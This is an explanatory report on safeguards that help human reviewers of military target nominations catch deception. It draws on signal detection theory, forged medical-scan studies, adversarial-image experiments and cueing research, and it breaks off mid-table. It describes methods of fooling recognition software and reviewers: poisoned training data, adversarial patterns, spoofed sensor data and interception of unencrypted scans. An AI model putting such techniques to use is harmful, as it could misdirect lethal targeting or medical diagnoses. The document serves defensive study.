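# Safeguards that help human reviewers of military targets catch deliberate deception

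## Target review, deception and the catch rate

Target review is the check a person makes on a proposed target before a commander approves it for attack. Armies reviewed targets long before they used software to find them, but recognition programs can now propose targets faster than a staff of analysts. These programs search drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals for anything that resembles enemy equipment or activity. A nomination is a proposal awaiting review, whether a program or an analyst made it. A nomination is false if the proposed target is not lawful or is not the one the commander intended. False nominations may result from ordinary error or from enemy deception.

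Policy on military AI relies heavily on human reviewers. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this gives a false sense of security, since putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself remove the risks of using it. The protection reviewers provide needs to be measured, and it depends on both the catch rate, which is the share of false nominations they reject, and how many valid nominations they reject.

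### From detection to approval

The United States has published its procedure in some detail, in the joint doctrine *JP 3-60* (2018) and in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on how staff should develop targets. When the instruction became public, Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted its warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic harm to the United States and its allies. In plain terms, the sequence is roughly as follows.

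1. A sensor operator, an analyst or a recognition program detects an object that might be a target.
2. Staff nominate it. They enter it in a military database and open an electronic folder with images, a location and an account of what the object does for the enemy. A separate quality-control reviewer sends inadequate folders back.
3. Intelligence agencies compare the folder with their own reporting, a step with the American name of vetting. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies for imagery and for signals each vote to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain.
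4. Operations staff and a legal adviser check the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Protected places such as hospitals and schools sit on a separate no-strike list.
5. Trained staff estimate the harm that a given weapon would do to people and property nearby.
6. The commander approves, amends or refuses the resulting list.

Vetting seems to offer the best chance of exposing a deception, because an agency with a different source may have information that the image does not show. For example, a missile battery that looks real but has never sent a radio signal should raise suspicion. But vetting is optional, and *JP 3-60* advises commanders to reserve it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of civilian use, on the ground that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly advise against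 skipping it. An agency abstains if it has no reporting of its own on the object, and the commander can proceed even if an agency votes to disagree.

Reviewers have more time for planned targets than for fleeting ones. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow agencies ten working days to answer a vetting request, or 48 hours if the command can justify the hurry, and suggest about 20 candidates per session. Fleeting targets, such as a launcher that will drive off, fall under dynamic targeting, which normally deals with the current 24 hours. Staff find the object, fix its position and identity, track it, decide, strike and assess. The same general standards apply as for planned targets, though *JP 3-60* allows for a less detailed picture of the target before the strike. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete nearly the whole sequence with much less coordination.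 *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting from the war against Iran that the American Maven system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armed forces can use decision-support programs at every stage of targeting, including vetting and approval. If the program that proposed a target also summarises the file a reviewer uses to check it, the check may repeat the program's original mistake.

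### How deception reaches the reviewer

The oldest method of deception is the decoy, such as an inflatable tank or a wooden gun, which may have a heater inside so that it looks real on an infrared camera. Camouflage makes a real object look like something else or hides it. Recognition software has made a further method possible, the adversarial input, which is an object, pattern or data change that an opponent makes to cause the software to err. A painted pattern may look only odd to a person but still cause the software to mislabel the object.

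An enemy can also corrupt the data instead of altering the scene. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, list spoofed sensor readings during operations and "poisoned" training data, which teaches a model subtly wrong behaviour that testers may struggle to find. They also list outdated data as a danger. Data can become outdated without any enemy action, but an enemy who knows the records are old can exploit them. American rules guard against this by having commands set a date after which old intelligence no longer supports a target, and a target past that date comes off the list. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend re-evaluating the stored coordinates of aimpoints only every five years.

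*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an opinion essay by a US Army Reserve officer, cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert. Decoy artillery and misleading movements drew one side's strikes, and that side lost around half its force. Talbert concedes that this evidence is second-hand and short on detail. It shows that a large army practises deception against targeting, but gives little indication of how often it works against a modern force.

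All of these methods can make the software nominate a false target or miss a real one. Target review gives a reviewer the chance to catch only the first failure, because no reviewer sees a target that the software never nominated. Talbert gives an example of the second failure from a training exercise, in which a system watching hotel cameras lost a man who left by a side door with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's feed below others where it had stronger matches. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the man's uneven walk, but only after another sensor suggested that he had gone.

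Reviewers who check only the software's nominations cannot find a target it failed to flag, such as a launcher hidden under a net. Someone has to search a sample of the unflagged imagery again. The catch rate does not include these missed targets, so an army could reject every decoy its software nominated and still miss every hidden launcher.

### Measuring a reviewer

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how people tell two kinds of thing apart on uncertain evidence. Military applications usually treat the enemy target as the signal, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) does for people working with autonomous weapons. To study deception, it helps to treat a false nomination as the signal instead. A hit is then the rejection of a false nomination, and the hit rate is the catch rate. A false alarm is the rejection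 of a valid nomination, and a miss is a false nomination that goes through to a strike.

Suppose that each nomination gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Valid nominations scatter in a bell curve around a low average, false ones in a similar curve around a higher average, and the two curves overlap. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. With $H$ for the catch rate, $F$ for the false-rejection rate and $z$ for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve,

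$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are false. A reviewer with a catch rate of 70% rejects 14 of the 20 and lets 6 through. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the 980 valid nominations, that adds 49 wrongful rejections. The formulas give $d' \approx 2.17$ and $c \approx 0.56$, which means the reviewer distinguishes false nominations from valid ones fairly well and leans towards approval. Even so, only 14 of the 63 rejections are right. A commander who looked into them would find the reviewer wrong more than three times out of four, and might well ask for fewer objections.

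The table shows what could happen next.

| Reviewer | False nominations caught (of 20) | False nominations let through | Valid nominations held back (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, $d' = 2.17$ | 14 | 6 | 49 |
| Same sensitivity, more suspicious | 18 | 2 | about 184 |
| Same sensitivity, more trusting | about 9 | about 11 | about 10 |
| Better sensitivity, $d' = 3$ | about 18 | about 2 | 49 |

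Telling reviewers to be more careful may only move them from the first row to the second, where they catch more decoys because they reject more proposed targets of every kind. Better evidence or better conditions can move them to the last row. If a trial reports a higher catch rate but not the false-rejection rate, readers can't tell which of these happened and have good reason to distrust the result.

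Where should the criterion sit? The theory has an answer that maximises expected value. The reviewer should reject once the evidence favours "false" over "valid" by a ratio of

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false rejection}}{\text{cost of a miss}},$$

where $p$ is the share of nominations that are false. At 2% the first factor is 49. The reviewer in the example rejects at a ratio of about 3.4, which would be the best policy if a strike on a false target were between 14 and 15 times as bad as holding back a valid one. Now keep those costs and that sensitivity, and let false nominations become ten times rarer. The best criterion moves so far towards approval that the catch rate drops from 70% to about 29%. Nobody in this calculation has grown tired or lazy.

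To estimate these quantities for real people, it helps to ask how sure they are as well as what they decided. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports a study of people who check the matches that face-recognition software proposes. Volunteers rated each pair of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same). The researchers then calculated the hit and false-alarm rates at six cut-offs along the scale, which let them plot the whole trade-off from one set of answers. The same method would suit target review, a similar task in which a person has to decide whether a resemblance proposed by software is real.

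### Four ways to miss a false nomination

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It covers errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, such as by approving a decoy as a target. It also covers errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alert came, such as by overlooking a launcher the software didn't flag. Accurate software may make these errors more common. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

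The prevalence effect is the rise in missed items when the items searched for are rare. The shift in the best criterion is one reason to expect it, but its size in people has to be measured in experiments, many of which concern airport X-rays. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection the longer a person watches for rare events. Because it depends on time on the task, it can appear within a single work shift even if the share of false nominations stays the same.

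Correlated error is the tendency of two checks to fail on the same items. If a second reviewer also catches 70%, and fails independently of the first, the 6 false nominations that got through become about 2. If the second reviewer falls for the same decoys, all 6 remain. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 17 people judged objects from a simulated drone in virtual reality, with 2.5 seconds for each. A coloured marker showed whether an AI took the object for a target, and the participants knew that it could be wrong. The researchers then combined the individual answers into simulated teams. In poor light, majority votes of eight people were right 99% of the time when the marker was right. When it was wrong, they were right 42.6% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss and slightly worse than votes of two. The wrong marker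 had removed the benefit of adding people, although the teams were simulated and few reviewers work at that pace.

Five safeguards address these weaknesses:

- Reviewers can look at unmarked sensor imagery, without the boxes and scores that software draws on it, before they see the software's verdict.
- An independent second reviewer can judge the nomination without knowing what the first one decided.
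- Supervisors can slip injected test targets, whose true nature they know, into the normal flow of work to measure the catch rate and keep false items from becoming too rare.
- Commanders can limit the workload and set a minimum time for each review.
- Red teams, who play the enemy, can stage deceptions against the people and the machine together.

### What military trials have measured

An army could measure its catch rate by planting deceptions among real target nominations and counting how many the reviewers reject. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills (2024)* proposes a similar drill, in which an AI system makes deliberate mistakes and operators have to find them by cross-checking other data. The paper's military example is hypothetical.

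The experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to a measurement. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the wing taper, wingtip shape and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, after their first answer, they received a recommendation from an "AI" or a "human analyst", which might be wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

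When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show it, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, according to adjusted estimates. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a machine made little difference.

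That is encouraging, but 92% is not a catch rate. The cadets gave their own answers before they saw any advice, while a target reviewer usually starts from the nomination. The measure counts only changed answers, so it doesn't record a failure when a cadet started with the wrong answer and the adviser agreed. Skill may also explain some of the gap between the cadets and the public, although the researchers adjusted for it. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to guessing between two options. No enemy had designed the pictures to deceive anyone. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and say the wider evidence on how militaries interact with AI is limited.

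Secrecy is one likely reason for the gap. The current American manual on fleeting targets, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, and an army that had measured how often decoys fool its reviewers would have good reason to keep the figure from the people who make decoys. The other reason is that the right answer is rarely known in war. A strike may reveal a decoy afterwards, but if a reviewer turns a nomination down, often nobody learns whether it was valid. Hospitals can follow patients until a diagnosis is clear, and airports know which bags their own testers packed. Both also handle enough cases to count rare failures. Most of the evidence on the five safeguards therefore comes from hospitals and airports, and its value for targeting depends on how similar the conditions were to those of target review.

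### Three tests for borrowed evidence

In the West Point experiment, four of the nine possible conditions involved wrong advice. The averages that Baker and colleagues report imply that about one marker in six was wrong. Such frequent errors give people a good reason to stay alert that a reviewer who sees one false nomination in 50, or in 500, does not have. A high catch rate in a study with so many errors therefore probably overstates the rate to expect in real targeting.

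A catch rate measured against a fixed set of images describes the deceptions in that set, and it may start to go out of date once the other side learns the result. An enemy who sees which decoys draw fire will build more of those, just as a smuggler may change methods after a seizure. Evidence from hospitals can still show how attention fails, but it doesn't show how an opponent adapts, because a tumour does not change its appearance when radiologists learn to recognise it.

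Both military-style experiments gave participants between 2.5 and 10 seconds to decide, which resembles only the most hurried review of a fleeting target. Reviewers have days to assess a planned target, and the danger there is more likely to be a false or outdated record that every agency relies on than a rushed glance. Even a well-run study of quick visual decisions is weak evidence about that problem.

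## Radiologists tested on manipulated scans

Several research teams have altered medical scans to see whether radiologists, who train for years to find small abnormalities, would notice. These studies are the closest published tests of expert reviewers against deliberate deception. Some of the forgeries added a cancer, which is roughly like a false target nomination because the reviewer sees convincing evidence of something that isn't there. Others removed a cancer, leaving nothing in the image to prompt the reviewer to look, much as a net hides a launcher.

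### Forged cancers in CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) had three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read lung CT scans, some of which software had altered. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that together show the inside of the body in three dimensions. The researchers trained the software to add realistic nodules, which are lumps that may be cancerous, to healthy lungs and to replace real nodules with healthy tissue. Each radiologist read 80 complete scans, spending about ten minutes on each. The software had added a fake cancer to 30 of the scans and removed a real one from another 30, and the remaining 20 were untouched. Nobody told the radiologists what the experiment was for or that some of the scans were fake.

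Nearly every forgery fooled the radiologists, with Mirsky and colleagues reporting success rates of 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones. Counted by patient, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with a fake cancer added, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with a real cancer removed. Lack of skill can't explain this, since they got 59 of 60 readings of untouched scans right. They judged that about a third of the fake cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned visual noise where the software had erased a nodule, and the others mentioned nothing.

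The researchers then explained the attack and asked the same radiologists to pick out fake, real and removed nodules in 20 more scans. The radiologists now caught 30% of the added cancers, up from about 1%. One of them recognized several forgeries from a recurring pattern. They still missed 90% of the removed cancers, the same rate as in the per-patient count before the warning.

The radiologists suspected tampering more often in untouched tissue than in places where the software had erased a cancer. They recognised the tampering in 2 of 30 judgements about erased cancers, and suspected a removal in 5 of 23 judgements about places with no cancer and no tampering. They also had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues expect that a radiologist who is this likely to be wrong may choose not to report a suspicion. A target reviewer with a vague doubt about a nomination would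 be in much the same position.

The experiment was small, with only five scans of each kind in the second round. The task also changed along with the warning, from diagnosing patients to looking for forgeries, so the gain can't be attributed to the warning alone. Detection does seem to depend on the quality of the forgery. In a side test, one radiologist looked at 20 scans, half of which had a stored picture of a cancer crudely pasted in. The radiologist caught all ten fakes but also called three of the ten genuine scans fake.

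### Training and false alarms on mammograms

Besides being warned that forgeries exist, reviewers can be trained to recognize them. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested such training on five breast imaging specialists. The researchers used software to make cancers appear in or disappear from mammograms (breast X-rays). They first gave the altered images to a diagnostic program, which misdiagnosed the altered versions of 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images it had originally diagnosed correctly.

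The radiologists labelled each image as real, not real or unsure, and did not have to make a diagnosis. In one early session, all 100 images were genuine, but the radiologists did not know this. They labelled between 8% and 47% of the images as not real or unsure. Asking people whether an image is authentic can itself make them doubt many authentic ones.

The main session mixed 218 real images with 218 fakes, and individual radiologists caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Each then trained on 100 examples without an instructor or written explanation. Each example showed an original, its forged version and an image of the difference between the two. Afterwards the radiologists judged 440 new images, half of them fake. In the table, a radiologist "doubted" a real image if she called it fake or was unsure.

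| Radiologist (years in breast imaging) | Fakes caught before training | Real images doubted before | Fakes caught after training | Real images doubted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Average | 46% | 17% | 49% | 22% |

Radiologist 2 caught 14 percentage points more of the fakes, but she also doubted 16 points more of the real images. Her sensitivity, $d'$, was about 0.4 both times, so she had become more suspicious of everything without getting better at telling fakes from real images. Radiologist 3 improved most usefully, catching 16 points more of the fakes while doubting 3 points more of the real images. Radiologist 1 gained almost nothing and doubted more than twice as many real images, and the least experienced radiologist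 got worse at finding fakes.

Zhou and colleagues are fairly hopeful about these results. They argue that training helped the more experienced readers, and that hospitals could tolerate some extra false alarms because someone can recheck the doubtful images. But on average, the course added 3 points to the catch rate and 5 points to the false alarms, which doesn't support much optimism about it. A better course might do more. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, a 2022 study of synthetic heart images, nine physicians initially did no better than chance, and their average score rose by about 20% on a second round.

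More time did not obviously help either. The five radiologists averaged between 7 and 19 seconds per image in the main session before training. The fastest was the most accurate, and the two slowest had the lowest overall scores. People who find a task hard tend to take longer over it, so this doesn't prove that extra time is useless.

### Newer forgeries

Mirsky's and Zhou's teams had to train their own forgery software, but by 2026 researchers could produce convincing X-rays by describing what they wanted to a general-purpose image generator. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Tordjman and colleagues of 17 radiologists in six countries. In the first phase, the radiologists diagnosed 154 X-rays and rated their quality without knowing that ChatGPT had generated half of them. Only seven of the 17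 noticed that the set contained fakes, according to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The fakes were also convincing as medical evidence, as JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both fake and real images.

Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they told real images from fake ones with 75% accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and years of experience made no difference. They did better than Mirsky's radiologists did after their warning, but the fakes were easier to spot in one respect. ChatGPT had generated the whole image, so any part of it could contain a mistake, whereas Mirsky's software changed a small region of a genuine scan. The 75% figure also counts both fakes caught and real images accepted, so it doesn't show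 how many false alarms the warning caused.

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists looked at 1,600 chest X-rays one at a time and judged whether each was real. They caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real images. They caught 56.1% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a genuine X-ray of a healthy person, presumably because the genuine anatomy and texture left fewer mistakes to find.

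The researchers then showed each radiologist the fakes of this second kind that they had missed, each beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists now picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for one generator and 84.4% for the other. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but the scores overstate how many fakes the radiologists recognised. They knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake, so guessing alone would have given 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised about 63% of the fakes they had missed before. Wang and colleagues point out that a hospital rarely has a matching real image to hand. Target reviewers may be better off, since an army often has earlier pictures of the same place, or pictures of the same type of vehicle that it knows to be genuine.

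Other recent results vary widely. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, a 2026 study of brain scans, two experienced neuroradiologists could barely tell synthetic images from real ones, flagging 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real ones as fake. They labelled most images as real, even though half were fake and their task was to find the fakes. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* (2025) tested 32 gastroenterologists on images from two generations of forgery software. They recognised every fake from the older software but 22.7% of those from the newer one, and senior doctors did no better than trainees.

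### Software detectors and signatures

Software can also look for forgeries. Tordjman and colleagues gave four AI models the same sorting task as the radiologists, using the ChatGPT images. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, was right 85% of the time, and GPT-5, from the same company, 83%. Llama 4 Maverick was right 59% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On fakes from a different generator, accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%, according to the RSNA release. A detector's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which forgeries it is given, and military reviewers are unlikely to know which generator an enemy used.

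A specialised detector can do better. In May 2026 the company AI or Not (2026) announced that its product had caught every fake in a set of images from Tordjman's study, with an overall accuracy of 95%. If half the images were fake, as in the original experiment, the product wrongly flagged about one real image in ten. The radiologists in the experiments did not have a detector's verdict. Such a verdict might help a reviewer catch more fakes, but automation bias would apply to it as well.

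Mirsky and colleagues, Tordjman and Wang all recommend that scanners attach a digital signature to each image when they take it, so that detecting a change doesn't depend on a person noticing it. The signature is a code calculated from the image with a secret key, and it no longer matches if someone changes the file. The standard format for medical images already allowed for signatures in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use them. They also showed, with a hospital's permission, that an intruder could intercept scans on their way to the archive, because the hospital did not encrypt them. Checking signatures should catch far more of this type of deception than asking radiologists to look harder, and it should cause few false alarms if the equipment works properly.

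### Patterns designed to fool software

The forgeries described so far changed what an image appeared to show, but some adversarial inputs add only a faint pattern. If such patterns affected only software, a human reviewer would be a good defence, because a person would see that the software's label was wrong.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people altered photographs for about 63 milliseconds, then had them choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers had added patterns to the photographs that were designed to mislead ten recognition programs at once, and had adjusted the programs to imitate the blur of human peripheral vision. As a control, they added the same patterns upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but does not fool the software.

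People made more mistakes when the patterns were the right way up. In some trials neither answer was correct, for example when the picture showed an aeroplane and the choice was cat or dog. In those trials, people chose the animal the pattern was meant to suggest more often than chance would predict, so the pattern did more than make the picture harder to see. With no time limit, however, people generally recognised the objects correctly.

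Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in errors under brief viewing at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then tested whether any effect remains when people can look for as long as they like. Each viewer saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and had to say, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. In 52% of trials with the faintest added patterns, people chose the version that the software would have chosen, where chance is 50%. A neural network did so in 85.3%. People made few mistakes when asked simply what a picture showed, even with stronger patterns.

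The effect on people is therefore real but tiny, and it matters mainly when two answers are almost equally plausible. A reviewer with even a few seconds to look should not mistake a bus for a tank because of a faint pattern. There is less evidence about hurried reviews, because these studies compared a fraction of a second with unlimited time and tested little in between. Baker and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds in their drone experiment, about 40 times as long as Elsayed's viewers had.

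People may also be able to work out how a pattern affects a program. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled a program and asked them to guess its wrong answer. In the first experiment, people chose between two labels and picked the program's label 74% of the time. Most people also did better than chance with computer models of solid objects whose surface texture misled the software from several angles. This is the case closest to a painted vehicle. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people could help defend against such attacks.

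Dujmović and colleagues dispute the finding in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They argue that people made educated guesses from simple features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for this, agreement with the software fell almost to chance.

For target review, the possible influence of the software's label matters more than the dispute. Zhou and Firestone remark that some of these images seem to make sense once one knows the label. Their participants knew the software had been wrong, while a target reviewer receives the label as a proposal that is probably right. A person who reads "missile launcher" before looking at an ambiguous shape may find the resemblance more convincing than someone who sees the shape first.

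### How much carries over to targeting

Fakes were far more common in these experiments than false nominations are likely to be in practice. They made up half of the images in the mammogram test and 80% in Wang's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how alert the radiologists were. If the radiologists' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same when fakes were rare, a reviewer given 1,000 nominations, 20 of them false, would catch 9 of the false ones and miss 11. The reviewer would also reject about 74 valid nominations, so only about one rejection in nine would be right.

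Mirsky's first round is less open to this objection. Three quarters of the scans were forged, but the radiologists didn't know that any were, so the high share could not have put them on guard. Their near-total failure is probably the best indication of how reviewers perform in normal work when they don't suspect deception. Target reviewers should at least know that decoys exist, and the CT results suggest that this knowledge helps somewhat in catching evidence that has been added.

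Fakes would be harder to catch if the opponent could adapt. The researchers built their forgeries to be convincing, but no forger got to see which fakes the radiologists had caught and then try again. The pattern that one of Mirsky's radiologists noticed is the sort of flaw a forger would fix in the next version. Tordjman and colleagues have published a list of telltale signs, such as overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines, which forgers can also read. Such knowledge can go out of date quickly. In the polyp study, doctors who recognised every image from one type of software missed more than three quarters of those from the next.

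Review times are harder to compare. Ten minutes with a CT scan is long compared with the time available to review a fleeting target, but the 7 to 19 seconds that radiologists spent on each mammogram is close to a hurried review. Forgeries fooled most of the experts at both speeds. When false evidence is in the image itself and looks right, more time with that image may not reveal much, and a second source of information would probably help more.

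Changing a scan file is most like tampering with sensor data between a drone and the reviewer's screen, and digital signatures should work against that in both settings. They would not expose a physical decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, because the image of it is authentic. But a decoy has to stay convincing from other angles, at other times of day and to other sensors, while Mirsky's software had to fool people who saw only one scan. A target reviewer who can ask for another pass of the drone, or check whether the launcher has ever moved, has options that the radiologists in these experiments did not. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch physical decoys, and the rate could be higher or lower than any measured here.

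## Experiments with marked and unmarked imagery

A reviewer will ask for another sensor pass only if something about the nomination looks doubtful, and the software's marks may make doubt less likely. An overlay is anything that software draws on an image, such as a box around a suspected launcher, a label, or a confidence score. Raw sensor data is the image without those marks. An army could show reviewers the raw image before the overlay, beside it, or instead of it. No published trial seems to have compared these arrangements on working target reviewers, but experiments since the 1990s have measured how marks on an image change what people notice and decide.

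### Cues that pull attention away from other targets

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an experiment on helmet displays that point soldiers towards targets. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work. Sixteen people, eight of them Army personnel, sat in a small room with hilly terrain shown on its walls and searched the terrain for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of these targets, the display showed an arrow pointing towards the target, which turned into a lock-on mark once the target came into view. The display cued every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers, and the cues never pointed at the wrong thing.

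About one trial in ten also contained a nuclear device. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and made it contrast more with the background than the other targets did. It always appeared close to a tank or a soldier, and the display never cued it.

The mines give the clearest measure of the benefit of cueing, because participants searched for them both with and without a cue. They found the cued mines much faster and were about equally accurate either way. The drawback appeared with the nuclear device, which participants reported 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank. Each trial ended once participants had reported one object, so anyone who followed the arrow straight to the tank had no further chance to notice the device. Some of the difference may also come from the tanks,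 since they always appeared with a cue.

The position of the lock-on mark also affected performance. In one version the mark sat directly over the target, and in the other it stayed at a fixed place on the display. Participants were slightly less accurate at telling friend from foe when the mark covered the target. They had to judge this from the direction the object was facing, and Yeh and colleagues point out that a mark over the target can hide such details. However, participants found more of the nuclear devices that appeared near soldiers when the mark was over the target. Target review is more like telling friend from foe than searching a hillside, so a box over the object can hide some of the evidence a reviewer would use.

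In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens later had sixteen military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets, using cues that were correct either 100% or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues helped less with expected targets but also drew less attention away from unexpected ones. More realistic terrain made participants rely more on the cues when the cues were reliable.

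An accurate program may therefore be the most likely to stop a reviewer from searching the rest of the image. That matters for deception because the signs that expose a decoy, such as a lack of vehicle tracks leading to it, often lie outside the box the software draws. An enemy might also put a decoy that the software reliably marks near something the reviewer ought to see. Both experiments measured whether people overlooked a second object, and in the 1998 study the cued object was always a real target, so neither tested these possibilities directly.

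### Boxes in the wrong place

If a box narrows attention, a less specific alert might be safer. *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (Goh, 2005) compared two kinds of cue for people searching X-rays of luggage. Some participants saw a direct cue, a green circle around the suspected item. Others saw an indirect cue, a green border around the whole image, which warned them that the bag might contain such an item without showing where it was.

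The circle worked better than the border. People relied on it more appropriately and did better when the program behind it was more reliable, whereas a more reliable border was not much better than a less reliable one. Eye tracking showed that people with the circle spent more time inspecting the target. In a second session without any aid, participants who had previously used an aid did better than those who hadn't, and the gain was largest for those who had used the more reliable circle. One likely reason for the circle's advantage is that a circled item is easy to check, while someone who finds nothing in a bordered image can't tell whether the program is wrong or the item is well hidden.

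The obvious danger is a circle around the wrong item. In a related experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searched greyscale X-rays for knives. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students missed most of the knives when the mark was elsewhere in the image. Huegli and colleagues then ran a similar test on professionals.

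One experiment recruited 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to judge each bag, and 24% of the bags contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. Simulated software drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It framed 75% of the bombs and put 32 frames on bags without a bomb. For one group of screeners, all 32 wrong frames were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. For a third group, they were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

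Screeners missed roughly 8 percentage points more of the knives when some of the wrong frames were on bags with weapons. That average understates the effect on the wrongly framed bags, because even in the group where every wrong frame was on a bag with a weapon, only half of the knife images had a wrong frame. If the frames made no difference to the other half, they raised the miss rate by about 16 points where they appeared. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent.

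The screeners missed knives even though they knew that a frame could be wrong in exactly this way, had practised with feedback, and usually recognised that the framed object was not a bomb. They had therefore not simply believed the software. Huegli and colleagues suggest that people may stop searching once they have dealt with the frame. A target reviewer could make the same mistake by checking whether the boxed object resembles a launcher and then moving on.

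They advise airports to send every flagged bag for a further search, such as a hand search or an explosives trace test, instead of letting a screener clear the alarm from the image. The nearest equivalent in targeting would be to require evidence from another source for each nomination, however good the image looks. The experiment doesn't show that images without frames would have been safer, because all three groups worked with frames.

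### Marks and scores on medical scans

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on medical scans. Huegli and colleagues cite two mammography studies (Alberdi et al., 2004; Kunar et al., 2017) in which misplaced marks did more harm than the misplaced frames did at the airport. They also cite eye-tracking work by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, which found that people mainly inspect the marked areas.

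Newer programs may suggest a diagnosis as well as a location. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller test on brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that may burst. Nine readers judged 20 scans both with and without AI marks, and on some scans the AI had mistaken a harmless variation in the blood vessels for an aneurysm. This closely parallels a false nomination, because the software presents a natural lookalike as the real thing and a person has to reject it. The table groups both studies' results by reader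 experience, which the two teams may have defined differently.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
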